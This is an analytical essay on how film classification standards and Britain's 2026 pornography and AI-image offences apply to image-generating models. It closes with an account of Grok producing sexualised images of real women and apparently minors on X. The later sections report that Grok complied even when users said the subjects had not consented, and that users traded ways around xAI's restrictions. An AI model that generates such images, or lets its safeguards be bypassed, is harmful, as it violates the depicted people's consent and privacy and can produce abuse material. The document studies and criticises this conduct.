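Members watched the entire DVD and had two days to consider it, but they could not agree on whether the actors looked 18. An image-model provider has less evidence and less time. The minority's use of dialogue fits the rule that text may lower a character's apparent age but never raise it. The majority was willing to let context soften the age rule. That may be defensible for a 1975 film with known performers, but it would set a dangerous precedent for a company that makes new pictures on request.

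### Pornography has stricter rules than drama

In Britain, only licensed sex shops may sell videos rated R18, a separate category for explicit material involving consenting adults. R18 allows less sexual violence than the 18 rating does.

The BBFC refuses four kinds of pornographic material because of the risk of harm. As listed in Revealing Reality's *Violent and Abusive Online Pornography*, a survey report the board commissioned, they are:

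- physical violence, such as choking
- non-consensual sexual activity, whether real or simulated
- incest between direct family members
- adults role-playing as children

A drama that stages a rape can receive an 18, but the board refuses a certificate to a pornographic video that stages one, even if its performers are consenting adults. The board assumes that pornography is meant to arouse, so staging an assault in it presents the assault as arousing. The performers' consent doesn't change that, much as Canada's Supreme Court held in *Butler* that consent could not make degrading material acceptable.

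The BBFC applies a different rule to explicitness. In 2009 it gave Lars von Trier's horror drama *Antichrist* an 18, although the film includes close-up images of real sex. The BBFC's *Antichrist (2009)* explains that the board's guidelines allowed such images at 18 only if the context exceptionally justified them and the film was not a "sex work", meaning one made mainly to arouse.

An image-model provider that followed the BBFC's approach would allow an explicit picture of two consenting fictional adults but restrict who could get it. It might allow an assault scene for a screenwriter, but would refuse the same scene to someone who wanted it for arousal. The provider would therefore need to know why the user wants the picture, which is the hardest fact for it to establish.

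Australia's X18+ rating for explicit films was stricter still in 2011. It excluded all violence and coercion, and also fetishes such as spanking and bondage between consenting adults. This rule is easier to enforce than a test of harm, but it bans depictions of some harmless private tastes along with those of abuse.

### What the public thinks

Judges in Canada could estimate the community's tolerance from their own knowledge, whereas the BBFC consults the public. It consulted 12,000 people in 2023, its largest consultation so far, and the resulting guidelines took effect on 1 May 2024, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*.

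The BBFC says its research repeatedly shows that sexual violence concerns people most. Advanced Television's *BBFC launches new Classification Guidelines* (2024) reported that people were also more worried about violence in general than before, though they broadly supported the existing approach. Readly's *Ratings Rumbles* (2024) notes that people objected to sexualised and misogynistic insults but were relaxed about cannabis.

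A sample of 12,000 is large enough to show fairly well what the public accepts, but it can't establish which scenes cause harm, because most participants have no special knowledge of the subject.

The board also commissioned the survey in Revealing Reality's report. Between 29 April and 6 May 2025, 2,021 British adults who had chosen to watch online pornography in the previous three months answered questions about the four kinds of material the board refuses. Of the respondents, 35% had seen at least one kind. Physical violence was the most common, at 19%, followed by incest at 16%, non-consensual activity at 14% and adults role-playing as children at 10%.

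Among respondents, 80% would support rules to stop platforms publishing pornography that depicts violence or abuse, and 88% would support requiring platforms to verify that everyone shown is a consenting adult. Support was lower among people who watched pornography at least once a day.

These results are striking because the respondents used pornography themselves and might be expected to resist new rules. But the results have limitations. Respondents reported their own exposure, and seeing just a thumbnail or a title counted. About half of the respondents were women, although men are more likely to use online pornography, and women were more likely to support checks on performers (93%, compared with 84% of men). The BBFC also has an interest in the outcome because it has offered to audit online pornography.

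The 80% figure is also hard to apply to invented images. The question covered pornography that "depicts" violence or abuse and did not distinguish recordings of real assaults from performances. Someone could support the rule mainly to protect performers, a reason that doesn't apply to images made without them.

### Inconsistent and paternalistic?

Critics say boards contradict themselves. Desperate Living's *Last Straw Dogs On The Left* (2021) mocks the idea that *Straw Dogs* could be too dangerous to see in 1999, 28 years after its release, but safe to watch at home three years later in a version with more sexual violence.

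The restored footage is a partial answer to this criticism, because the longer version had a different meaning. But another distributor had submitted the original uncut film by 1999, and the BBFC's *Straw Dogs* record shows that the board refused a second distributor that year. The board must therefore also have changed its mind.

The reversal on *The Human Centipede 2* is harder to defend. In June 2011 the board said that cuts were not viable because the unacceptable content ran throughout the film. Four months later it passed the film with about 3% of its running time cut, and its president, Quentin Thomas, said the cuts dealt with all of the board's concerns, as Index on Censorship's *UK* reported. Empire reported the decision with open amusement in *Human Centipede 2 Gets A Certificate*. Cuts that small can't change what a film is about or whose perspective it takes, so either a few images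 accounted for most of the risk or the June statement was too strong.

In Australia, witnesses told the Senate committee that judging scenes by their "impact", the guidelines' central test, was vague and subjective. A family group said the test had led to very inconsistent decisions. Another witness complained that R18+ was already so restrictive that Australia banned films that adults in other countries could buy.

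After the 2011 refusal, Six asked how adults could be forbidden to choose whether to see a film, and compared Britain to China. But he admitted in Sinema's *Human Centipede II director angered by BBFC’s ‘stiff upper lip’* (2011) that the ban had brought him enormous publicity.

The BBFC agrees that adults should be free to choose what they watch, within limits. It says the Video Recordings Act obliges it to consider harm to viewers and, through their behaviour, to society. It also says human rights law requires it to respond proportionately, so it prefers cutting a film to refusing to classify it. According to a BBFC policy statement (2012), the public also wants adults to choose but worries about how sadistic material affects inexperienced young men and vulnerable viewers.

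This reply depends on evidence of harm, and the published evidence is mixed in quality. The board says a substantial body of research suggests eroticised depictions of rape may affect some viewers' attitudes and behaviour. For *Irréversible*, it relied on one psychiatrist's advice. The anti-censorship site Melon Farmers objected that the research behind the 2012 policy had a sample of 35 people. Detailed discussions with 35 people can help explain why a scene disturbs them, but can't show how common that reaction is or whether the scene makes anyone dangerous.

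Classification boards are inconsistent partly because they publish their reasons and are willing to revise them. The BBFC publicly admitted that its 2001 cuts to *I Spit on Your Grave* were excessive. An image model's refusal usually comes with no reasons, so a user can't tell whether the company has changed its rule or its classifier has made a mistake.

### An AI tool on HBO Max's catalogue

The BBFC now uses AI to do some of its viewing. It had to classify HBO Max's entire catalogue before the streaming service launched in Britain in March 2026, so it built a tool that scans each programme and flags violence, nudity, strong language and similar issues for its compliance officers. In a release on its annual report, the BBFC says the job took six months and would otherwise have taken about 1,570 officer working days.

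The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a dozen officers could do 1,570 days of work in about six months without any tool. The release doesn't include the number of officers who worked on the catalogue, so the saving is unclear.

Officers still set every final rating and wrote the content advice. They also corrected the tool's mistakes, some involving red paint, according to The Guardian's *The Pitt and Game of Thrones spinoff given age ratings* (2026). The BBFC has also been using a government grant of nearly £1 million to develop a tool called Mira, which records the strength, severity and timing of each issue. The BBFC says Mira can spot details that people miss, while people still oversee decisions.

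This is a sensible division of labour. Software can find every scene with nudity far faster than a person, who may also get bored during a long series. But the decisions on *Straw Dogs* and *The Human Centipede 2* depended on whether a victim seemed willing and whose pleasure the audience shared. An officer can use a list of timed scenes to see where to look for those things, but the BBFC has not claimed that its tool can judge them.

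### What a board has and an image model lacks

A classification board judges a finished film. *Irréversible* reveals the significance of its events only gradually, and *The Last Duel* shows the same encounter from different perspectives, so a single frame from either could be misleading. xAI's rules for Grok refer to the American R rating, which applies to a whole film, but an image model has only a request and one picture.

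A board also has more time than an image service, which has to respond in seconds or minutes. The BBFC examined *A Serbian Film* on 13 August 2010 and sent the distributor its list of cuts on 25 August, even though it was rushing to meet a festival date. The discussions over *The Human Centipede 2* lasted nearly four months, during which the distributor could propose a new version and the board could explain what was still wrong with it. A user whose image prompt is refused can usually only guess which part to change.

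Other bodies can review a classification board's decision. A British distributor has six weeks to appeal to the Video Appeals Committee. In Australia, the minister sent *Salò* to the review board, and opponents of the film then went to the Federal Court. The court's role is limited because it is not supposed to replace the board's assessment with its own, according to a ruling quoted by Melon Farmers (2010).

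A provider could copy some of this for the small number of users who need it. A film-maker could submit a script and storyboard, and a human reviewer could read them and approve the project instead of each image. This would cost money and favour professionals over amateurs, but the reviewer would see something close to the whole work.

For everyone else, the BBFC's questions about presentation are the most useful to borrow, because a reviewer can partly answer them from a still. A picture can emphasise a victim's fear or her nudity, and it can place the viewer behind the attacker's shoulder or beside the person he is attacking. It is much harder to tell, without the rest of the film, whether her apparent calm is shock, consent or a flaw in the drawing.

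## Britain's 2026 offences on realistic pornography and image generators

The BBFC refuses to certify pornographic videos that show choking, incest between direct family members or adults role-playing as children, so nobody in Britain may sell them on disc. Its refusals never applied to websites, and people could legally keep much of this material at home. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), possessing or publishing such material became a crime in England and Wales on 6 November 2026. The new offences also cover pictures of invented people who look real.

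### The 2008 offence and the Bertin review

An older offence already covered the most violent pornography. The *Guide to UK Pornography Laws 2026*, by the defence solicitors JD Spicer Zeb, traces it to the case of Jane Longhurst, who was killed in 2003 by a man who had been looking at violent pornography online.

Section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* makes it a crime to possess an "extreme pornographic image". Prosecutors must prove that the image is pornographic, that it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and that it explicitly and realistically shows one of a short list of acts. They must also prove that a reasonable person would think the people in the image are real. The original list covered acts that threaten life, acts likely to cause serious injury to intimate parts of the body, and sex with corpses or animals. Parliament added rape and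 other non-consensual penetration in 2015. The maximum sentence is three years, or two for images involving corpses or animals.

"Pornographic" has the same meaning here as in the law on cartoons of children, so jurors decide whether the image was made mainly to arouse, taking into account any story it belongs to. A screenwriter who keeps a realistic image of an assault as part of a storyboard therefore has a good argument that it isn't pornographic, but the argument is weaker for someone who keeps only the image.

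Pornography showing strangulation was on the 2008 list only if the act threatened someone's life. In February 2025, an independent review for the government by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, recommended banning all such pornography. The review found that choking was "rife" on mainstream sites, according to *Online pornography showing choking to be made illegal, says government* (Frost, 2025). It also found that pornography had made choking seem a normal part of sex and had encouraged a belief that it is safe because it does not kill.

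Bertin also told peers in December 2025 that 40% of young women report having been strangled during sex, and called the link between online violence and offline harm undeniable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The figure is alarming, but it can't establish where people learned the practice. If choking became more common in pornography and in people's sex lives over the same years, pornography might have spread it, or producers might have been following their customers' tastes. The first explanation seems likely for teenagers with little sexual experience.

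The Home Office made a slightly more careful claim in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), its human-rights analysis of the strangulation offence. It said there was clear evidence that pornography shapes young people's sexual behaviour and expectations, but said only that pornography "may encourage emulation". The evidence mostly concerned strangulation, and the department treated suffocation as similar enough to ban as well.

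Bertin also wanted to widen the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main law against indecent photographs of children, to cover anyone who "appears to be or is implied to be a child". That would have put pornography with adult actors under the same offence as recordings of real abuse, which carries up to ten years in prison for distribution. In *new laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* (2026), the government instead announced a separate offence with lower maximum sentences. That seems right, because an adult pretending to be a child has not suffered what an abused child has.

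### Three kinds of image

The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the official guidance, explains the three offences. Their full definitions are in sections 104, 106 and 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself:

1. **Strangulation or suffocation.** One person strangles or suffocates another.
2. **Sex between relatives.** The image shows penetrative sex between people who are, or are pretending to be, close relatives. The list runs from parents and grandparents to half-siblings, uncles and aunts, and includes relationships by adoption. Step and foster relationships count only if one person is, or is pretending to be, under 18.
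3. **Adults portraying children under 16.** The image shows sexual activity of any kind between at least two people, one of whom is, or is pretending to be, under 16.

Possession carries up to two years in prison for the strangulation and relatives offences and up to three for the under-16 offence. Publishing any of the three kinds of material carries up to five years. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

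The limit on step-relatives follows the law on sex itself. The government wanted to ban only portrayals of sex between relatives that would be illegal in real life, and sex between adult step-siblings is legal.

Unlike the 2008 offence, none of the three requires the image to be grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene. Jurors who thought a choking scene mild would still have to convict if it met the definition.

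### One picture, four captions

Strangulation is visible in a picture, so under section 104 the reasonable person only has to look at the image. Because kinship and pretended age usually aren't visible, the reasonable person under sections 106 and 107 also considers "any sound or information associated with the image", such as a title or a line of dialogue.

Suppose an image model makes a photorealistic, explicit picture of an invented man and woman, who both look about 40, having penetrative sex. The user clearly wanted it for arousal. Every row of this table refers to that same picture.

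| Caption saved with the picture | Offence under section 106? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Nothing suggests that they are related |
| "Brother and sister" | Yes | A reasonable person would think they were related or pretending to be |
| "Stepbrother and stepsister" | No | Both look adult and nothing suggests otherwise |
| "Grandmother and grandson" | Probably not | They look the same age, so the claim is fanciful |

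The last row depends on an exception in both sections. People are not "pretending" to be related, or to be under 16, if it is fanciful that what they pretend is true. The Home Office gives the example of an adult who wears a nappy and plays a baby. In its view, such scenes are about regression and humiliation and do not sexualise children.

The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) gives a harder example in its analysis of the under-16 offence. The offence is not meant to cover someone who is clearly an adult and whose only sign of childhood is a school uniform. The Act has no such rule about uniforms, so jurors would have to decide whether it was fanciful that the person was under 16. That is easy if the performer is 45 and much harder if the performer is 20.

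Information counts in a possession case only if the defendant possesses it, and in a publication case only if the defendant published it with the image. If one person posts a picture captioned "Brother and sister" and another saves the file without the caption, the person who posted it has committed an offence, but the person who saved it may not have.

It is less clear whether a prompt counts as information associated with an image. A user might ask for a picture of siblings and receive one with no caption, while the service stores the prompt and the picture together in the user's account. The Ministry of Justice considers that people generally possess what they keep in a personal or cloud account, so prosecutors could argue that the user possesses the prompt too and that it is associated with the image. A court could reasonably accept this, since the prompt is the best available evidence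 of what the picture is supposed to show.

### AI-generated images

According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance, the offences cover only pornography showing people who appear real to a reasonable person. The guidance does not mention AI, but this test makes the picture's origin irrelevant. The Act also uses the 2008 definition of an image, which covers moving or still images "produced by any means".

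Baroness Levitt, the minister who presented the strangulation offence to the House of Lords, said that it covers acted, posed and AI-generated scenes, provided the people look real to a reasonable person. JD Spicer Zeb reads the other two offences the same way, and the wording of the Act supports this. An obvious drawing would fall outside all three offences, although a drawing of a child could still be a prohibited image under the law on cartoons.

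Under sections 104 and 106, the reasonable person decides whether the people are real by looking at the image. Section 107 also takes the accompanying information into account, so a defendant might argue that a label saying "AI-generated" showed that nobody in the picture was real. The government may not have intended this, because the Home Office describes the viewer as judging from the image alone whether the people are real. The argument would not help a defendant whose picture shows a realistic figure who looks like a child, because the 1978 Act already covers computer-made images that look like photographs. For AI-generated images, section 107 therefore adds most where a figure looks adult but the text presents the figure as a child.

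Publishing includes giving an image to another person by any means, so on a plain reading an image service that serves British users publishes the images it gives its customers. The Act exempts companies that merely transmit, cache or host other people's material, but a company whose own model generated the image has done more than that. The offences are also priority offences under the Online Safety Act 2023, so the platforms it covers must take proactive steps against such images. The maximum fine under that Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

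A safety classifier that analysed only finished pictures could enforce the strangulation rule reasonably well, but not the rule on relatives, because it could not distinguish between the four rows of the table.

### Performers' consent

If two adults agree to a choking scene and enjoy it, it is still illegal for someone else to keep the video. Levitt acknowledged that much of this material will not show an unlawful act, and gave that as a reason for the two-year maximum. The government is concerned that viewers may come to think of strangulation as ordinary and try it. A performer's consent doesn't reduce that risk, and may increase it if the viewer can see that the performer is willing. Canada's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about degrading pornography in *Butler*.

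Consent can give a defence to someone who directly took part in the act. They may keep the image if the act involved no non-consensual harm, and may share it only with the others who took part. For the relatives offence, the participants must not actually be related, and for the under-16 offence, nobody shown may actually be under 16. The defendant must prove all of this. Scotland has a stricter version of the strangulation offence, which will start on a date set by Scottish ministers. Its defence applies only if no real strangulation or suffocation took place, so a couple could keep a video of an acted scene but not of a real one.

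The participants' defence protects films of real acts more readily than AI-generated images of the same acts. A couple in England may film themselves in a consensual choking scene and keep the film. If they used an image model to make a realistic picture of themselves doing the same thing, they could not easily use the defence, because there was no act for them to take part in. They would have to argue that they had a legitimate reason for possessing the picture, which is a separate defence that the Act does not define. It is hard to see why the law should treat the picture more strictly when only the film involved real choking.

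### Classified films and extracts

Section 64 of the 2008 Act exempts films that the BBFC has certified, as the law on drawings also does. Someone who owns *Irréversible* on disc therefore doesn't have to show that its rape scene is not pornographic.

Here too, an extract loses the exemption if someone evidently made it solely or mainly for arousal. A lecturer who copied the scene to teach a class on film violence would keep the exemption. An extract that loses the exemption isn't automatically illegal, because prosecutors still have to prove every part of the offence.

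The exemption, which the Home Office says gives film-makers an objective standard, applies only after the board has certified a film. During production, a director who generated realistic shots for a thriller would have to argue that the shots were not pornographic or that there was a legitimate reason to hold them. Both arguments should succeed for a serious film, but they would be harder to make for a user with a single explicit picture and an idea for a screenplay.

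### Objections and the government's answers

The civil-liberties case against these laws dates from the 2008 offence. Index on Censorship complained that people suspected of having the wrong kind of pornography could expect police to search their homes and could lose their reputations before any trial. It saw the offence as a way around the Obscene Publications Act, which campaigners had long considered too permissive. This objection is stronger against the 2026 offences, because they cover less extreme material that more people are likely to have.

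The government replies that the right to private life has limits. It discusses *Chocholac v Slovakia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a ban on prisoners having any pornography, because the ban was indiscriminate and left no room to consider individual cases. Britain's offences name specific kinds of image and leave people free to keep the rest, which probably answers the legal point. An American court could not accept this argument for possession at home, where *Stanley v. Georgia* protects even obscene images of adults.

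The case for the strangulation offence is the strongest, because strangulation is physically dangerous and viewers can easily copy it. The Home Office says the pornography covered by the under-16 offence can lead viewers to real abuse images, and that there is some evidence that viewing those can lead to abuse. It concedes that there is limited evidence that role-play pornography leads directly to child abuse. On pornography showing sex between relatives, the Home Office's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) says only that it is "possible" that viewers could develop a sexual interest in a family member.

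The government defends the offences on moral grounds as well as on grounds of harm. European human-rights law lets states restrict private life to protect morals, and the Home Office relies on this, arguing that the law should reinforce the message that incest and sex with children are illegal. This will not persuade people who think the state should punish only harm. The argument also applies poorly to depictions of strangulation, since the government accepts that the act shown is often lawful.

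The Home Office also argues that the offences protect performers who never agreed to the recording or its release. That is a good reason to worry about real pornography, and the Act separately lets ministers require sites to check performers' consent. But a fully synthetic image has no performers, so a ban on it has to be justified by the image's effect on viewers and by public morals.

Defence lawyers may object more to the burden of proof. A defendant has to prove a defence on the balance of probabilities, whereas prosecutors must normally disprove one. The government answers that the defendant is the one who knows why they have an image or whether it arrived unasked. It also says the terms are clear enough for people to know what is illegal. In *Criminalising Extreme Pornography*, the legal scholars McGlynn and Rackley thought some confusion over the 2008 offence seemed inevitable. The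 new offences reuse that offence's definition of pornography and add the word "fanciful" to it.

The government's treatment of people who already had the images is harder to defend. In November 2025 the Home Office said that anyone who had acquired strangulation images before the ban would be protected, because it thought making people search through all their images and delete some would be disproportionate. In guidance published on 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Justice told the public to do that. It explained that possession is a continuing act, so anyone who still had such an image on 6 November, three weeks later, would be committing an offence.

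For the two later offences, the Home Office pointed out that people had also had to delete their images when Parliament extended the 2008 offence to rape in 2015. A ban that exempted existing collections would certainly be hard to enforce, because police would have to prove when someone had saved each file. But the burden that worried the Home Office in 2025 had not decreased.

Artists also have a complaint. The Home Office accepts that a ban on possession generally bans creation, because anyone who creates an image also possesses it. It considers the effect on artistic expression too remote to matter, particularly because people may keep pornography they made with a consenting partner. That doesn't help someone who makes a picture alone with an image model, for the same reason that the participants' defence doesn't.

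### Tools made for child abuse images

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model adapted to produce it was not. The government's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that offenders adapt ordinary models and sell them for significant profits. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, found one webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

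Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a data file or an online service. The images include realistic ones and drawings that count as prohibited images, but the Scottish version of the offence, in section 74, leaves out drawings. Section 73 covers Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence under all three sections is five years, and company officers who consent to or connive in the offence are liable along with the company. The Act also bans the supply of tools for undressing adults in photographs.

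According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. In the Act itself, developers have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use for". A company that trains a general model and tries to prevent abuse has not made it for producing forbidden images, even if a determined user gets one out of it. The wording gives less protection to someone who publishes a model tuned for explicit images in general and learns that many users want it for images of children. It is a defence not to have known, or had cause to suspect, what the model was, but each warning the publisher receives weakens that defence.

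The Act became law in April 2026, but the official text still marked this offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force, on 25 August. The guidance announcing the 6 November date covers only the three pornography offences.

Figures on AI-made abuse images come mainly from the IWF, and they are easy to misread. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a government press release, compares the first ten months of 2024 and 2025:

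| IWF figures for AI-generated material | January to October 2024 | January to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports acted on | 199 | 426 |
| Individual images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Share in the most serious legal category | 41% | 56% |

Reports more than doubled, as stated in the release's headline, but each report is a webpage that may contain one image or hundreds, and the number of images and videos fell by about 14%. The factsheet gives a 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos, to 3,443 in 2025, which implies that the IWF found only 13 the year before. That is a serious increase, and the absolute numbers describe it better than the percentage. All of these figures count what one charity found and assessed, so they don't measure how much material exists.

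### Permission to test a model

A company has to try to defeat its safeguards to know whether they work, as OpenAI's staff did with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. In Britain, an attempt that produced a child abuse image would itself be a crime. According to the same press release, developers could not test for this at all because they risked prosecution.

Section 111 lets a minister create defences for people the government has authorised to test AI systems. Testers could check whether a model was built to make illegal images, or whether an ordinary model could produce them. The government has said it would authorise organisations such as AI developers and the IWF, and would convene experts to help prevent leaks of illegal images and protect testers' wellbeing. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees.

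The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a minister has to make regulations and then approve each tester before anyone is authorised. Until then, a developer that tests its model for this material in Britain takes the same legal risk as before.

Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers can provide a testing defence. It covers CSAM, extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and the new strangulation offence, but not the offences on relatives or on adults portraying children under 16. The government added those two to the bill months after it had announced the testing power, so the omission may be an oversight. Ministers can amend the list by regulation. If they don't, a company testing whether its model takes account of a caption about siblings will depend on a court accepting testing as a legitimate reason to have the picture.

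## Grok and sexual images of real people: what consent requires

Britain's new pornography offences apply whether or not the people in a picture exist. If the people are real, most of us would first want to know whether they agreed to it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualise photographs of real women and some minors. Nothing in the process established that anyone had agreed.

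### What happened on X

xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed Grok, opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. That date comes from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, which Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. The company has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users started from ordinary photographs that people had posted online, and Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets. Grok had its own account on X, which posted pictures publicly, so strangers could see them as soon as the person who had asked for them.

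Estimates of the scale count different things. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a group that audits online platforms, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women. These figures don't show how many images were made without consent, since they may include invented people and users who wanted a picture of themselves at the beach.

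The estimate of 23,000 sexual images depicting children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites it as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The group extrapolated the figure from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days. The estimate therefore rests on about a hundred pictures, which implies a sampling error of about a fifth in either direction, so "at least" is too strong. It also includes sexualised images of people who looked like children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. Even the low end of the range is more than 1,600 pictures a day.

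xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying users, while Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and other countries opened investigations. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this limit "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*).

The restrictions had gaps. Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company was slow to respond when users openly traded ways around its limits. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when users stated that the subjects had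 not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That finding is the most damaging of the three because providers can usually say, with some justice, that they cannot know whether the person in a photograph agreed, but in these tests users had told Grok that the person had not.

A small safety team and permissive instructions appear to be among the causes. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the final quarter, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Virginia quotes xAI's published instructions for the model, which told it to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage, though those words should have made it more cautious.

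The company says that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly.

### Cases against X, and one against a user

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The duties Ofcom is enforcing apply to services where users encounter one another's material. X is such a service, but a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it may not be. Ofcom then announced an audit in which its staff would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled.

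In October, Ofcom narrowed its case against X to illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X fixed this fault, which Ofcom described as not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no provisional or final finding of a breach. If Ofcom finds one, it can fine the company. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it.

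The European Commission's investigation was also undecided on 3 December. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must do a yearly assessment of the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three reports and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them and had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" in one. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. Her argument seems hard to rebut, at least for the version of Grok that posts on X.

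Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection law. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits the companies made from the violations, and an order to stop. The choice of law is clever because a state can argue that the company misled customers about its safeguards without proving that each picture was a crime. But Rankin notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, and the states will have to prove the allegations themselves.

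xAI has meanwhile gone after a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM, its first such case, while it faced other suits arguing that the company was responsible, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. There is no need to choose between them. A man who asks for an illegal image is responsible for asking, and a company that could have refused is responsible for supplying it.

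### Why an R rating doesn't help

In January 2026, Musk wrote on X that Grok, with adult content switched on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones, in line with what R-rated films show. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary with each country's laws.

An R rating means American cinemas should admit people under 17 only with a parent or adult guardian. The people who rate films judge who should watch them. They don't ask whether an actress agreed to undress, because the production should already have settled that. Under the actors' union's basic agreement with the studios, a performer must consent in writing before a nude or sex scene, and the document must describe the extent of the nudity and the physical contact. If a studio pasted an unwilling woman's face onto a body double, the film could still get an R because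 the nudity on screen would be the same.

A provider can use the rating to judge roughly how much nudity an adult audience will accept. That is of some use for images of invented adults, but none for a photograph of somebody's colleague. Musk's statement did exclude real people, but xAI had a problem because its editing tool worked on photographs of them.

### Three laws on consent

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It defines consent as an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. It covers images that show uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a woman's nipple, and images of sexually explicit conduct. To convict someone of publishing a fabricated image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

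- the person did not consent to publication
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm

The maximum sentence is two years. For images of minors it is three, and prosecutors must instead show intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The Act has exceptions for police work, legal proceedings and medical or educational purposes, and for people who publish images of themselves.

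The criminal part of the law was already in force when the Grok images appeared, but the duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a request was not, because platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, has to send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

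In England and Wales, the law covers creating these images as well as sharing them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a realistic fabricated intimate image of an adult without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consented. Requesting such an image is a separate offence, and a reasonable excuse is a defence to both. These offences took effect only in February 2026, weeks after the worst of the Grok episode, although sharing the images was already a crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then addressed the suppliers of nudification tools.

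The European Union's ban targets AI systems. Its preamble allows companies to develop systems that can generate nudes, but requires adequate safeguards if a system could foreseeably produce non-consensual ones. Safeguards can include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, and providers must also correct reported misuse. Grok would have had great difficulty meeting these requirements in early January.

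The ban doesn't cover edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the sexual activity shown. According to the text quoted by Jarovsky, such an edit "shall not constitute manipulation", so someone can brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background. The ban also exempts doctors treating a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

| | United States (Take It Down Act) | England and Wales | European Union (AI Act) |
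|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image privately | Not covered | An offence | Usually not covered, because the Act's rules for users exempt personal, non-professional activity |
| Publishing it | An offence, subject to the conditions above | An offence | Left to other laws |
| Supplying the tool | Not covered | An offence | Banned if such images are its purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
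| Deadline for removal | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours | No fixed deadline |

The removal deadlines come from *Targeted and Ignored*, for which Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that sexual deepfakes affected 50 members, 46 of them women. Eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live on the sites. For another 22, a page with the member's name and biography or portrait linked to an AI tool. Others had only search results that might refer to deleted or non-existent material. Eight is still a lot for one parliament, and putting a politician's portrait beside an undressing tool encourages visitors to make more of these images.

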